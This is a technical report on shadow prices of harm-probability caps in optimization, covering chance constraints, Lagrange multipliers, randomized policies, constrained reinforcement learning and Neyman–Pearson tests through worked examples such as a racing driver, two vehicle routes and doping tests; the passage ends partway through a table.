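# Shadow prices of harm-probability caps in safety-constrained optimization

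## Caps on the probability of harm and the price of loosening them

A harm-probability cap is a limit on the probability that a plan ends in a defined harmful event. Engineers, banks, grid operators and designers of AI systems all use such caps. In an optimization problem, each cap has a shadow price, which is the extra reward that loosening the cap slightly would allow. Economists call it a shadow price because no market quotes it and it has to be calculated from the problem.

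A racing driver gives a simple case. She wants the fastest lap she can manage, and her team accepts at most a 0.1% chance of a crash. Braking later saves time and makes a crash more likely. Write R for the expected reward (here, the seconds she saves over a cautious lap), P(harm) for the probability of the harmful event, and δ for the cap. Her problem is then:

maximize R subject to P(harm) ≤ δ, with δ = 0.001.

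She chooses a policy, which is a complete rule for how to act. It specifies where to brake at each corner and what to do if the rear of the car starts to slide. The definition of harm matters as much as the cap on its probability. If "crash" means contact with a wall, a spin onto the grass doesn't count toward the cap.

### Heating oil and the origin of chance constraints

A requirement of this form, that an event's probability stay below (or above) a stated level, is called a chance constraint. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the idea began with a heating oil planning model for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of a fuel whose demand depends on the weather. The modellers first treated the problem as a game against nature and looked for the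 plan that did best against the worst weather. This seemed a poor description of the weather because it treated it as a malevolent opponent with foreknowledge.

Standard Oil's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters could bring more than it could supply, as had happened several times. The modellers therefore wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". They gave the weather a probability distribution and wrote the policy as a chance constraint.

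Charnes, Cooper and Symonds presented the oil problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper then presented the general method for planning over time under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they showed that, under certain conditions, such a problem can be turned into one with no random elements.

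A planner can impose chance constraints one by one or jointly on a whole set of requirements, a distinction from this early work that still causes trouble in practice. Suppose the driver's team allows a 0.1% crash risk at each of twenty corners, and the risks are independent. The chance of a crash somewhere on the lap is then about 2%, twenty times what a 0.1% cap on the whole lap would permit.

### Why not cap the expected cost, or forbid the risk?

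A safety requirement can be written in other ways. *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints* (Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad, 2007) compares the main ones, using the example of a pressure that must not exceed a lethal level.

Constraining the expected pressure is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't directly control how often the pressure exceeds the lethal level. A limit on expected financial damage has the same weakness. Suppose one way of driving carries a 1% chance of a crash that costs $10,000 to repair, and another a 0.01% chance of a crash that costs $1 million. Expected damage is $100 in both cases, so a $100 limit allows both. The 0.1% cap on the probability of a crash rules out the first way of driving but allows the second, despite its more expensive crash.

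Whether a cap on the probability of harm is appropriate depends on the kind of harm. Andrieu and colleagues distinguish failures where all that matters is whether they happen, such as a fatal pressure, from failures that vary in severity, such as a power company's shortfall, where the amount and duration of unmet demand matter. They would keep probability constraints for the first kind. For the second, they prefer measures such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst outcomes and is easier to handle mathematically.

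A complete ban on risk is the case δ = 0. The driver can comply by not driving. Such bans make sense for laws of nature and for harms that a plan can exclude. For other constraints, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) argue in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that enforcing the constraint for every possible outcome may be too costly or even impossible, and that a chance constraint is the compromise.

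### The best-value curve

V(δ) is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve under the cap δ. The graph of V(δ) against δ is the best-value curve. It never falls as the cap loosens, because every policy that meets a tight cap also meets a looser one.

To illustrate the curve with invented figures, let x be the driver's crash probability in tenths of a percentage point, and suppose that her best driving at that risk saves 4x − x² seconds on average. Taking more risk saves more time up to x = 2, a crash probability of 0.2%. Beyond that, the car runs wide in the corners, so more risk makes her slower as well as less safe.

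| Cap δ | Crash probability she chooses | Seconds saved, V(δ) | Slope of V (seconds per 0.1 percentage point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.75 | 3 |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | 3.00 | 2 |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | 3.75 | 1 |
| 0.20% | 0.20% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.30% | 0.20% | 4.00 | 0 |

The shadow price is the slope of time saved against the cap. At the team's cap of 0.10%, it is 2 seconds per 0.1 percentage points, but this rate holds only for small changes. Loosening the cap to 0.11% saves 0.19 seconds, close to the predicted 0.2. Loosening it from 0.10% to 0.20% saves 1 second, half the predicted amount.

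### The multiplier and what it does

One can find the same price without drawing the curve. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the reward, with a weight:

L = R + λ(δ − P(harm)), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the multiplier. The objective L adds λ for each unit of the allowance a policy leaves unused and subtracts λ for each unit over the cap. For the driver under the 0.10% cap, L is 4x − x² + λ(1 − x). If λ is 1, L is largest at x = 1.5, which breaks the cap. If λ is 3, L is largest at x = 0.5, and she drives more cautiously than her team requires. If λ is 2, she chooses x = 1, which is exactly the cap, and λ matches the slope in the table. The multiplier equals the slope wherever V is smooth and maximizing L reproduces the true optimum.

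Slack is the part of the allowance that the best policy leaves unused. Complementary slackness is the condition that the multiplier times the slack is zero at the optimum: λ(δ − P(harm)) = 0. Under the 0.30% cap, the driver uses only 0.20%, so loosening the cap would not help her and its price is zero. A positive price therefore implies a binding cap, one that the optimal policy meets with equality. But a binding cap can also have a price of zero, as it does when the cap is exactly 0.20% and she uses the whole allowance. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published this condition in 1951, along with the others that characterize an optimum under inequality constraints. William Karush had stated them in a master's thesis in 1939.

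For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L without the cap is at least V(δ), because a policy within the cap has δ − P(harm) ≥ 0, so the credit cannot lower its reward. The right λ is the one that minimizes this upper bound on V(δ), and finding it is called the dual problem. For the driver, the bound is 3.25 seconds at λ = 1 and λ = 3, and it reaches its minimum of 3 seconds, which is exactly V(δ), at λ = 2.

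The estimate can be pictured with a ruler resting on top of the best-value curve, touching it without crossing it. The ruler's slope is λ, and its height at δ is the estimate. Boyd and Vandenberghe draw the same picture for cost minimization in *Convex Optimization*, with the line underneath. If the curve bends downward throughout, the ruler can touch it at the cap, and the estimate is exact. They add Slater's condition, which here requires some policy to be strictly safer than the cap. Without such a policy, the ruler may fit only if it is vertical, in which case there is no finite shadow price.

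Suppose the car has just two engine settings. The gentle one saves no time and never leads to a crash, while the aggressive one saves 4 seconds with a 0.2% probability of a crash. Under the 0.10% cap the driver must use the gentle setting, so V(δ) is zero. The curve is a step, and the lowest ruler rests on its two corners, passing over 0.10% at a height of 2 seconds. This estimate is 2 seconds above the true optimum, and that difference is the duality gap. The ruler's slope still gives a price, but it differs from the slope of V at the cap, where V is flat. Andrieu and colleagues warn that chance constraints often lack the convexity that would rule out such gaps.

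### A probability is an average of zeros and ones

Lagrangian methods for uncertain problems work on expected values, and a probability is one. Let the indicator 1_harm equal 1 on a lap that ends in a crash and 0 on any other lap. Its average over many laps is the crash rate, so

P(harm) = E[1_harm].

If r is the reward from a single lap, the Lagrangian becomes E[r − λ·1_harm] + λδ. The last term does not depend on how she drives, so maximizing L is equivalent to removing the cap and subtracting a penalty of λ for every crash. A shadow price of 2 seconds per tenth of a percentage point is 2,000 seconds per unit of probability, so a penalty of 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) per crash would lead this driver to the same pace as the 0.10% cap.

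Andrieu and colleagues build their solution method on this rewriting. They minimize a cost and require safety with probability at least π. Setting R to minus the cost and δ to 1 − π gives the form used here, with the same λ. They start from a method that adjusts the plan and the multiplier in turn, using one random sample at each step. The indicator is hard to use in this method because it jumps from 0 to 1. On a single simulated lap, braking slightly later usually leaves the indicator unchanged, so the sample can't be used to tell which way to adjust the braking point. To address this, they smooth the jump or compare results at nearby points.

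Small caps also take a lot of computation to check by simulation, because rare events seldom turn up in a sample. Nemirovski and Shapiro discuss a standard workaround, in which the planner draws many random scenarios and requires the plan to be safe in all of them. For a problem with 200 decision variables and a 1% cap, the general formula they cite requires 285,063 scenarios for 99% confidence that the resulting plan meets the cap. The number of scenarios grows at least in inverse proportion to the cap. Other methods take less computation, but they require assumptions about the structure of the problem and the source of the randomness.

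### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI safety proposals would make a bound on the probability of harm central to approving AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, and propose three components. A world model predicts the consequences of the system's actions and the uncertainty of those predictions. A safety specification defines mathematically which consequences are acceptable, and therefore what counts as harm. A verifier certifies, relative to the world model, how well the system meets the specification. One of the verifiers near the top of their scale gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure never exceeds the certified figure; a proof that the probability is zero is a special case. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to society,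 ideally through collective deliberation. They also require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A cap δ on the probability of harm meets that requirement, since a system at or below δ gains nothing on safety by reducing the probability further. But the system may still gain much more reward by moving closer to δ, and a gatekeeper that approves every action within the cap would allow this.

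The driver's team faces the same situation on a smaller scale. It chose 0.1% as the highest crash probability it would tolerate, and with the figures given earlier, that is the risk it gets on every lap. For anyone who sets such a cap, when does an optimizer use all of its permitted risk, and when does it use less? And if the multiplier is 2,000 seconds per crash, what can the team learn from it about the driver, the track or the cap?

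## Two routes and a coin toss: when an optimizer uses up its whole risk allowance

An optimizer uses its whole risk allowance if a riskier policy would yield more reward and it can choose between policies at random. If it can't randomize, it may leave part of the allowance unused even though taking more risk would increase its reward.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which a vehicle can reach its goal by two routes. Route A has an expected cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure. Route B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance. The chance of failure may not exceed 1%.

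A planner limited to one route must pick A, because B breaks the cap. A leaves half of the allowance unused. With reward defined as minus the cost, V(1%) is −20. Raising the cap to 1.5% would let the planner switch to B and halve the cost. Raising it to only 1.1% or 1.4% changes nothing, so the slope of V at the cap is zero, and treating that slope as the shadow price of risk would wrongly imply that allowing more risk has no value here.

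Now suppose the planner tosses a fair coin before departure, taking A on heads and B on tails, and the vehicle keeps to that route until the end. The expected cost is the average of 20 and 10, or 15, which is 5 less than always taking A. The probability of failure is the average of 0.5% and 1.5%, or exactly 1%, which uses the whole allowance.

Without constraints, tossing a coin to choose between plans can't improve on the better plan, because the average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors against a player who ignores what you do, mixing your moves gains nothing over playing the best reply. A coin toss can help when risk is capped, which Ono and colleagues explain by saying that the cap and the objective work against each other "like two players within a controller". Route B is better, and although the cap prevents the planner from always taking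 it, a coin toss lets the planner take it half the time.

### The price of risk on the two routes

Suppose the planner takes B with probability q. The probability of failure is then 0.5% plus q percentage points, and the expected reward is −20 + 10q. For any cap between 0.5% and 1.5%, raising the cap increases the maximum expected reward at a rate of 10 units per percentage point. The multiplier λ is therefore 10 per percentage point, or 1,000 per unit of probability.

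The dual problem gives the same price without any coin. For each λ, the upper bound on V(δ) is the larger of the two routes' values of the Lagrangian L:

| λ (per percentage point) | L for route A | L for route B | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| 5 | −17.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| 10 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| 20 | −10 | −20 | −10 |

The lowest bound is −15, at λ = 10, so the dual value is a cost of 15. The best single route has a cost of 20, which leaves a duality gap of 5. Tossing a coin between the routes also saves 5. Ono and colleagues prove that the most mixing can save always equals the duality gap of the problem without mixing. The racing car with two engine settings had a gap of 2 seconds, which a coin toss also closes. If the driver uses the aggressive setting on half of her laps, she crashes on 0.1% of them and saves 2 seconds on average.

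At λ = 10 the two routes tie. If the planner's employer replaced the cap with a charge of 1,000 per failure, the planner would do equally well taking A every time, taking B every time, or tossing any coin, fair or biased. Taking B every time fails 1.5% of the time, so the right price alone doesn't guarantee that the planner meets the cap in this problem, whereas the racing driver had only one best pace under her penalty. Complementary slackness rules out every choice except the fair coin, because a positive multiplier requires zero slack.

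With one cap, an optimizer never needs to mix more than two plans, and with K constraints it never needs to mix more than K + 1. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves a related result for policies that randomize along the way instead of once at the start. With K constraints, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a policy that never randomizes. Under a single cap, such a policy randomizes in at most one situation, and only between two actions.

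### Why the cap binds

The general argument rests on the fact that expected reward and harm probability both average when a coin picks the policy. If the coin selects policy π₁ with probability t and π₂ otherwise, then

R = t·R(π₁) + (1 − t)·R(π₂) and P(harm) = t·P(π₁) + (1 − t)·P(π₂).

It follows that V is concave, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Take two caps δ₁ and δ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies under each. The mix has a harm probability of at most tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂, so it is a permitted policy under that intermediate cap. Its reward is tV(δ₁) + (1 − t)V(δ₂). The best policy under the intermediate cap does at least as well, so

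V(tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂) ≥ tV(δ₁) + (1 − t)V(δ₂).

Now suppose that some looser cap δ′ gives a higher value, V(δ′) > V(δ). Then every optimal policy under δ has P(harm) = δ.

To prove this, assume the contrary: some policy π is optimal under δ, but its harm probability p is below δ. Let π′ be the best policy under δ′, with harm probability p′. Since π′ earns more than V(δ), it can't satisfy the cap δ, so p′ > δ. Mix the two, choosing π′ with probability

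t = (δ − p)/(p′ − p),

which lies between 0 and 1. The mix has a harm probability of exactly δ, so it satisfies the cap. Its reward is V(δ) plus a share t of the extra reward from π′, which is more than V(δ). But V(δ) is the most that any policy can earn under the cap, so π can't exist. On the two routes p is 0.5%, p′ is 1.5% and t is one half, which is the fair coin.

The graph of V also shows this. If an optimal policy leaves slack, V must be flat between that policy's harm probability and the cap. Because V is concave and never decreases, it stays flat beyond the cap, so loosening the cap wouldn't help.

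*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that V is concave for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The paper's policies can choose actions at random at every step. Each policy has a record of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Any weighted average of two such records is the record of some policy, and expected reward is linear in the record, so V is concave. If rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, there is no duality gap. The paper also shows that the loss from representing policies with a neural network shrinks toward zero as the network approximates policies more closely.

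Their constraints apply to totals that build up step by step. The probability of at least one harmful event during a run isn't such a total, because a second violation in the same run must not count again. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds one bit of memory that records whether the run has already become unsafe. It shows that mixing policies makes the set of achievable combinations of cost and safety convex, and that pricing the constraint gives the true optimum, provided a finite optimal multiplier exists.

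### Large changes to the cap

When there is no duality gap, the multiplier also limits what large changes to the cap can do. No policy has a value of L above V(δ). Apply this to the best policy under some other cap δ′. Its reward is V(δ′) and its harm probability is at most δ′, so

V(δ′) ≤ V(δ) + λ(δ′ − δ).

This is the ruler from the earlier picture, resting on the curve at δ and never passing below it.

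The inequality implies that, for a looser cap δ′, λ is at least [V(δ′) − V(δ)]/(δ′ − δ), the slope of the chord from the present cap to the looser one. So λ must be positive if any looser cap would earn more. The product of λ and the extra allowance can overstate the gain but never understate it. Loosening the cap on the two routes from 1% to 1.5% saves 5, which equals this product. Loosening it from 1% to 3% also saves only 5, because the planner already takes B every time at 1.5%, but the product is 20.

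For a cap of zero, the inequality becomes V(δ) − V(0) ≥ λδ. If a plan without any risk exists, removing all risk worsens the objective by at least λδ. The racing driver's λδ is 2 seconds, and driving with no chance of a crash makes her 3 seconds slower. The actual loss can be far larger than λδ. Both of the planner's routes carry some risk, but suppose the planner can cancel the trip at a cost of 60. Cancelling raises the cost from 15 to 60, a loss of 45, while λδ is only 10. The first half percentage point of risk makes the trip possible, and the shadow price at 1% doesn't reflect that benefit.

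Schmid and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the multiplier, λ in this report's notation, lies between the slope of the chord to any riskier policy on the curve and the slope of the chord to any safer one. They also use it to show that dropping the cap raises the objective by at most λ times the resulting increase in harm probability, and that moving to the safest achievable policy lowers the objective by at least λ times the reduction in harm probability.

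The bracket doesn't always narrow to a single number. When a planner mixes a few fixed plans, V consists of straight segments with corners between them. In the two-route example with cancellation as an option, the slope of V is 80 per percentage point below a cap of 0.5% and 10 above it. At a cap of exactly 0.5%, every λ from 10 to 80 solves the dual problem. As part of a duality proof, *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that the multiplier can be any slope between the left and right derivatives of the value curve. An algorithm that reports one of these numbers may be reporting how fast value falls as the cap is tightened, how fast it rises as the cap is loosened, or something in between.

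### When part of the allowance stays unused

The proof fails if the planner has only a few separate plans and can't mix them, as with Route A. Ono and colleagues give a more realistic example, a simulated Mars landing with a 0.1% cap on the probability of failure. The best single plan within the cap has a failure probability of 0.016%, less than a sixth of the cap, because any plan that did better on the objective would exceed it.

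Such cases are less common when a planner can adjust its plans finely. In another simulation, Ono and colleagues planned a path around four randomly placed square obstacles in each of 200 problems. Mixing lowered the cost in 37 of them, often only slightly. In the other 163, the best single path was already optimal even with mixing allowed. By the result above, that path either used the whole allowance or had no riskier alternative with a lower cost.

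The cap also fails to bind when no riskier policy earns more. At a cap of 2%, the planner takes B every time and leaves half a percentage point unused. Much tighter caps can also fail to bind if the reward already counts the damage from harm. Suppose each failure costs the operator 2,000, in addition to the earlier costs. Route A then has an expected cost of 30 and route B an expected cost of 40, so the planner prefers A whatever the cap, and the multiplier is zero. The routes break even at 1,000 per failure, which is the original multiplier. At 600 per failure, the cap still binds, and the multiplier drops to 400 per unit of probability. A positive λ therefore measures the value of risk to the optimizer minus what the reward already deducts for harm.

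These results assume that the policy is optimal and the probabilities are correct. A planner that searches badly may leave some of its risk allowance unused, and one that underestimates risk may exceed the cap while calculating that its risk exactly equals the cap.

### Ten times the reward, ten times the price

If both route costs were ten times as high, A would cost 200 and B would cost 100. The fair coin would still be the best plan, because the risks alone determine how often the planner can take B. But λ would rise from 10 to 100 per percentage point.

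*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) gives the general rule that multiplying all the rewards by a constant ρ leaves the optimal policy unchanged and makes the optimal multiplier ρ times as large. To make training follow the same course, an engineer must also multiply the starting value of λ and the settings that control its updates by ρ.

A multiplier of 100 in one system and 10 in another is therefore no evidence that the first pushes harder against its cap. The designers may simply have chosen different units. A comparison needs a measure without units, such as

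λδ/V(δ).

This ratio is approximately the percentage by which the best achievable reward rises when the cap rises by 1% of its current value. For the racing driver with a cap of 0.10%, it is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. Raising her cap to 0.101% increases the time she saves from 3 seconds to about 3.02. The ratio is 0.86 at a cap of 0.05% and 0.40 at 0.15%. When there is a plan with no risk and a reward of at least zero, the ratio can't exceed 1, because V(δ) is then at least λδ.

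The ratio makes sense only if V is positive and has a meaningful zero point. On the two routes V is −15, so the ratio is negative. One could instead measure reward as the saving compared with cancelling the trip. If cancelling costs 60, V is 45 and the ratio is 0.22. If cancelling costs 30, V is 15 and the ratio is 0.67, even though the routes, the risks and λ are the same. Anyone who compares two systems by this ratio has to choose comparable baselines first.

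### A cap that holds only on average

The obvious objection to the coin toss is that it satisfies the cap only on average. Half the time the vehicle takes route B, where a passenger faces a 1.5% chance of failure, which is above the cap.

In Ono and colleagues' Mars landing example, the optimal mix picks a landing site with a 0.016% failure probability 84.9% of the time and one with a 0.574% failure probability the rest of the time. With 1,000 landers, of which 999 must land safely, they take this to mean sending 849 to the first site and 151 to the second. With one lander, they say, whether the plan violates the cap depends on the observer. Someone who knows the result of the coin toss may see a violation, but for someone who doesn't, the probability of failure is still 0.1%.

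The fleet reading is sound if only the total number of failures matters. About 0.87 of the one expected failure comes from the 151 landers at the riskier site. This may be acceptable for unmanned landers, but passengers assigned to the riskier group would have good reason to complain. The reply about the hidden coin is weaker, since whoever steers the vehicle must know which route it is on. If that person checked the plan against the cap again after the toss, they would find that B exceeds it.

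A designer who finds this unacceptable can require that every plan the system carries out have a harm probability of at most δ. In the two-route example, this rules out the coin toss and leaves route A, at a cost of 20 instead of 15. The extra cost is the duality gap, so the designer can calculate it before deciding. The gap varies widely between problems. In a path-planning problem with a 2% cap on collisions, Ono and colleagues find an expected path length of 104.2 with mixing and 130.8 without, so the stricter rule makes the path about a quarter longer. In the Mars landing problem, it adds only about 0.1% to the cost.

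Ruling out randomness can also make planning computationally harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) starts from the view that automated decisions should be predictable and trustworthy, which favours policies without coin tosses. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard for most common constraints, meaning that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. For a chance constraint, even finding a policy that satisfies it is NP-hard. Efficient methods do exist for finding the best randomized policy under a constraint on an expected value.

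Banning coin tosses doesn't protect each trip either. A planner could take route B whenever the last digit of the morning's temperature reading is odd, which would have the same effect as tossing a coin. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the concavity argument to policies that never randomize, for problems with continuous states and actions. To protect each trip, the cap has to apply after the planner has seen the temperature.

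Some researchers therefore impose a separate limit in each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single constraint pools the risk from all situations and so can't guarantee safety in any particular one. With separate limits, each situation has its own multiplier, and a neural network has to estimate them all. This makes training less stable, because an adjustment meant for one situation also changes the multipliers for others, which amplifies the oscillations these methods already tend to have.

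An average cap also gives an optimizer no reason to limit further damage once harm has occurred. Schmid and colleagues simulate a fishery that must keep its stock above 13 units for 100 periods with a probability of at least 75%. Below that level, the stock has almost no chance of recovering. Their optimal policy is to fish heavily early on and, if the stock falls below 13 units, to try to catch whatever is left, because the run already counts as a failure. This policy catches 130.13 units on average. An older method, which applies the penalty again in every period of violation, produces a policy that catches 121.69. That policy avoids building up penalties until near the end, when it depletes the stock. Schmid and colleagues call policies of the first kind potentially "controversial". They consider the formulation suitable for processes that restart many times from the same state and in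 which the constraint no longer matters after one violation.

The strictest alternative is a limit on the damage in every run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this with a limit on average damage in a small example where one action causes damage. Under an average limit of c, the best policy takes that action with probability c/(1 + c), which makes the expected damage exactly c, but the damage in individual runs varies widely. Under a limit of five units in every run, the best policy does exactly five units of damage each time.

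## A statistical test with a false-alarm limit: how the price changes as the cap tightens

After major bicycle races, laboratories test riders for banned drugs, an example that Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 2b*, uses to introduce tests with a false-alarm limit. A laboratory can go wrong by accusing a clean rider or by missing a doped one. Suppose the sport's rules let at most 1% of clean riders fail the test. This is a harm-probability cap in which the harm is a false accusation and the reward is the chance of catching a doped rider:

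maximize P(alarm | doped) subject to P(alarm | clean) ≤ α.

Statisticians write the cap as α instead of δ and call the reward the test's power. The cap applies only to clean riders, so the laboratory doesn't need to know how common doping is.

Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved this problem in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and their solution is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They treated a test as a "rule of behaviour" that limits how often the laboratory is wrong in the long run but can't establish whether a particular rider is clean. They compared the choice of α to Laplace's question of how many votes a court should need to convict. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and the danger to the community, and they left that balance to the investigator. They counted all false alarms as equally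 bad, whatever data had led to them.

### Spending a false-alarm budget

Brown explains the solution with a hiker who has $5 to spend on food and wants as many calories as possible. A $2 candy bar has 200 calories, a $3 bag of nuts has 270, a $2 bag of chips has 160, and a $1 box of crackers has 60. She should buy the food with the most calories per dollar first. If the store has only two candy bars, she buys both and spends her last dollar on a third of a bag of nuts, which gives her 490 calories. Another dollar would buy 90 more calories of nuts, so the shadow price of her budget is 90 calories per dollar.

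For the laboratory, the items are the possible test results. Let p₀(x) be the probability of result x for a clean rider and p₁(x) its probability for a doped one. Raising an alarm at x adds p₀(x) to the false-alarm probability and p₁(x) to the power. The power gained per unit of false-alarm probability is therefore p₁(x)/p₀(x), the likelihood ratio.

The Lagrangian leads to the same rule. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) writes it as

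L = P(alarm | doped) + λ(α − P(alarm | clean)), with λ ≥ 0.

Let φ(x) be the probability that the test raises an alarm at result x. Then

L = λα + Σ φ(x)[p₁(x) − λp₀(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum if the results are continuous. Each result contributes its own term, so the laboratory can maximize L one result at a time. It should raise an alarm wherever the bracket is positive, which means wherever the likelihood ratio is above λ, and stay silent wherever the ratio is below λ. At a ratio of exactly λ, either choice gives the same L. The multiplier is thus the cutoff on the likelihood ratio.

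A cutoff test with a false-alarm probability of exactly α is optimal. It leaves no slack in the cap, so its power equals the maximum of L, and no test within the cap can have higher power than that.

Neyman and Pearson used the reciprocal of λ as their multiplier, k = 1/λ. They minimized false alarms minus k times power, which puts the boundary of the alarm region where p₀ = k·p₁. Their k is the number of extra false alarms that one more unit of power requires. The proof in *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a particle-physics paper, weights false alarms by 1/λ in its own notation, so its λ is also the reciprocal of the shadow price.

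Engineers call the best-value curve V(α) the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the cap loosens slightly, the test can also raise an alarm at results whose ratio is just below the cutoff. Those results add about λ times as much power as false-alarm probability, so λ is the slope of the curve. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* calls this slope the "shadow price" of the false-alarm budget. The slope never rises as the cap loosens, because the test takes results in descending order of their ratios. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Hajek and Kang, 2022) accordingly describes the curve as continuous and concave.

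A laboratory that flagged every rider would catch all the doped ones, so V(1) = 1. If the best test under α misses some doped riders, some looser cap would allow more power, so the cap binds.

### Ten coin flips

When the results are discrete, the tester may have to randomize to make the false-alarm probability exactly α, as the vehicle did when it had only two routes. In one of Brown's examples, a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.8, and the tester sees ten flips. An alarm means declaring the coin biased.

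| Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if biased | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 10.7% | 110 |
| 9 | 0.98% | 26.8% | 27.5 |
| 8 | 4.39% | 30.2% | 6.9 |
| 7 | 11.72% | 20.1% | 1.7 |

Under a 1% cap, raising an alarm only at ten heads uses about a tenth of the allowed false-alarm rate. Adding every case of nine heads would bring the rate to 1.07%, above the cap. The optimal test always raises an alarm at ten heads and raises one at nine heads with probability 0.924. It uses exactly 1% and catches 35.5% of biased coins. The shadow price is 27.5, the ratio for nine heads, because a slightly looser cap would let the test raise more alarms at nine heads.

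A tester who keeps the cutoff rule but refuses to randomize can raise an alarm only at ten heads, and catches 10.7%. Raising an alarm at exactly nine heads but not at ten is a strange rule, but it stays within the cap and catches 26.8%. The tester can also use the order of the flips in place of a random number. If the tester raises an alarm at ten heads, and at nine heads unless the tail came on the first flip, the test catches 34.9% with a false-alarm probability of 0.98%.

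Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, derives an identity that accounts for the power each of these tests gives up. At the optimal λ, any test within the cap falls short of V(α) by the sum of three terms:

- λ times the unused allowance;
- the total of p₁ − λp₀ over results with ratios above λ where the test stays silent;
- the total of λp₀ − p₁ over results with ratios below λ where it raises an alarm.

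The test that raises an alarm only at ten heads leaves 0.90 percentage points of the false-alarm allowance unused. At a price of 27.5, this lowers its power by 24.8 points, which is its entire shortfall. The test that raises an alarm only at nine heads loses 0.6 points of power through unused allowance and 8.1 points by not raising an alarm at ten heads. None of the three terms in the shortfall can be negative, so a test is optimal only if all three are zero.

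### Tighter caps with a continuous measurement

Now suppose the laboratory takes a continuous measurement that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for clean riders and d for doped riders. Dividing the two densities gives a likelihood ratio at reading x of

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = exp(dx − d²/2).

This ratio increases with x, so the best test raises an alarm above some reading z. To use the whole allowance, z must be the reading that a clean rider exceeds with probability α. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, it follows that

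power = Φ(d − z) and λ = exp(dz − d²/2).

The table shows both for d = 2, along with the unit-free ratio introduced earlier, λα/V(α).

| Cap α | Cutoff z | Power V(α) | Price λ | λα/V(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.37 | 14 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.47 |

Each unit of extra risk is worth more under a tighter cap. Under a 5% cap, the laboratory raises an alarm at readings only 3.6 times as likely from a doped rider as from a clean one. Under a 0.1% cap, it has to let go riders whose readings are nearly 65 times as likely from a doped rider as from a clean one, and those are the first readings it would act on if the cap loosened.

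The shadow price λ rises about eighteenfold from the first row to the last, while the unit-free ratio less than doubles. Much of the rise in λ comes from measuring it per whole unit of probability, which becomes very large relative to the cap as the cap tightens. As before, the shadow price holds only for small changes. Loosening the cap from 1% to 5% raises power by 27 percentage points, less than half of the 57 implied by the shadow price at 1%.

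The price compares changes in rates, so a price of 14 also doesn't mean that the test catches 14 more doped riders for each additional clean rider it accuses. Suppose one rider in 1,000 dopes and the laboratory runs a million tests. Loosening the cap from 1% to 1.1% catches about 14 more of the 1,000 doped riders and accuses 999 more of the 999,000 clean ones.

The steady rise in price depends on the laboratory using the best possible test. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, note that many practical detectors apply a cutoff to a measured score, and that the resulting curve often falls short of the Neyman–Pearson optimum. Such a curve can have a dent, where tightening the cap lowers the slope. TU Berlin's text recommends replacing the dent with a straight line, which a tester can do by randomizing between the tests at its two ends.

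Estimating the price from data is harder than estimating power. Hajek and Kang note that a curve drawn directly from samples is a staircase, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. With 1,000 clean samples, each step is 0.1 percentage points wide, the same as the tightest cap in the table. They discuss replacing the staircase with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. They also derive a maximum likelihood estimate of the curve, which was considerably more accurate in their simulations.

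### A better detector can have a higher or a lower price

The normal case shows that the price of risk need not rise with ability, even though a more capable optimizer can do more with the risk it is allowed. Here d measures the detector's ability, which the laboratory can raise by taking more readings. If doping shifts each reading by half a standard deviation, the average of n independent readings has d = √n/2. The cap is 1% throughout this table.

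| Readings averaged | d | Power V(α) | Price λ | λα/V(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.09 | 6.2 | 0.67 |
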